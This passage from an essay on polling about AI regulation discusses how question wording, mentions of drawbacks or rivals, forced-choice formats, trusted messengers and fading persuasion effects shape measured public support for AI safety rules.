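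Mentioning a drawback or a rival can also change people's answers. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is better evidence of support for the standards than general support for safety would be, because people had to consider a drawback. But the question didn't mention that China might get ahead, and CBS News found that most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Opponents of the standards would mention China, and support would probably fall.

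Polls that let people call everything important can also give a very different picture from MaxDiff. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the Seismic test, where people had to choose between concerns, jobs easily beat existential risk. "Under human control" is also a much milder phrase than anything about extinction, and some people may have been thinking of a doctor checking a computer's diagnosis. The two polls were nearly a year apart, so opinion may have changed.

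Campaigners can use ratings to learn what the public will tolerate, but forced choices are more useful for choosing the first line of a leaflet.

Another problem with asking about "more" regulation is that people need some idea of how much already exists. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reports a German survey from June 2023 in which support for legal requirements on AI was strongly associated with whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate. The survey can't show which opinion came first. But it suggests that an American who believes AI companies already face strict federal testing might say no to "more regulation" and change their mind after learning that the companies don't.

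### Who gives the warning, and how long its effect lasts

None of the three studies gave people the same warning from different messengers, but the polls offer some clues about whom the public trusts. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. In Navigator's poll, people most trusted independent experts, from outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI.

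These results support naming independent scientists before company executives. But people who distrust Altman may still take notice when he says his own product could be dangerous, and people who trust experts to write rules may not be moved by a list of their names. In the Seismic test, messages about jobs and children did better when they described a risk than when they appealed to a consensus.

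The three studies also can't show whether any effect lasted. The New York University participants took 38 minutes on average to finish the task, including the final questions, and the Harvard audience answered the second survey the same evening. People might have forgotten most of what they learned within a week, or they might have read more about the subject.

Experiments on other subjects have found both effects that fade quickly and effects that last. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied where and when television advertisements ran early in the 2006 race for governor of Texas, and found strong effects on voters that mostly disappeared within about a week. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2016 that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers asked people to talk about times when others had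 judged them for being different. Conversations may have longer-lasting effects than advertisements, but the two experiments differed in much more than format, and neither was about AI.

Vael Gates's survey of AI researchers is still the longest follow-up on AI risk. About half of the researchers reported a lasting effect months after a single interview. Each had discussed the subject for most of an hour with someone who knew it well, and many could act on it in their own jobs. An equally persuaded member of the public usually has to find a way to act in their spare time.
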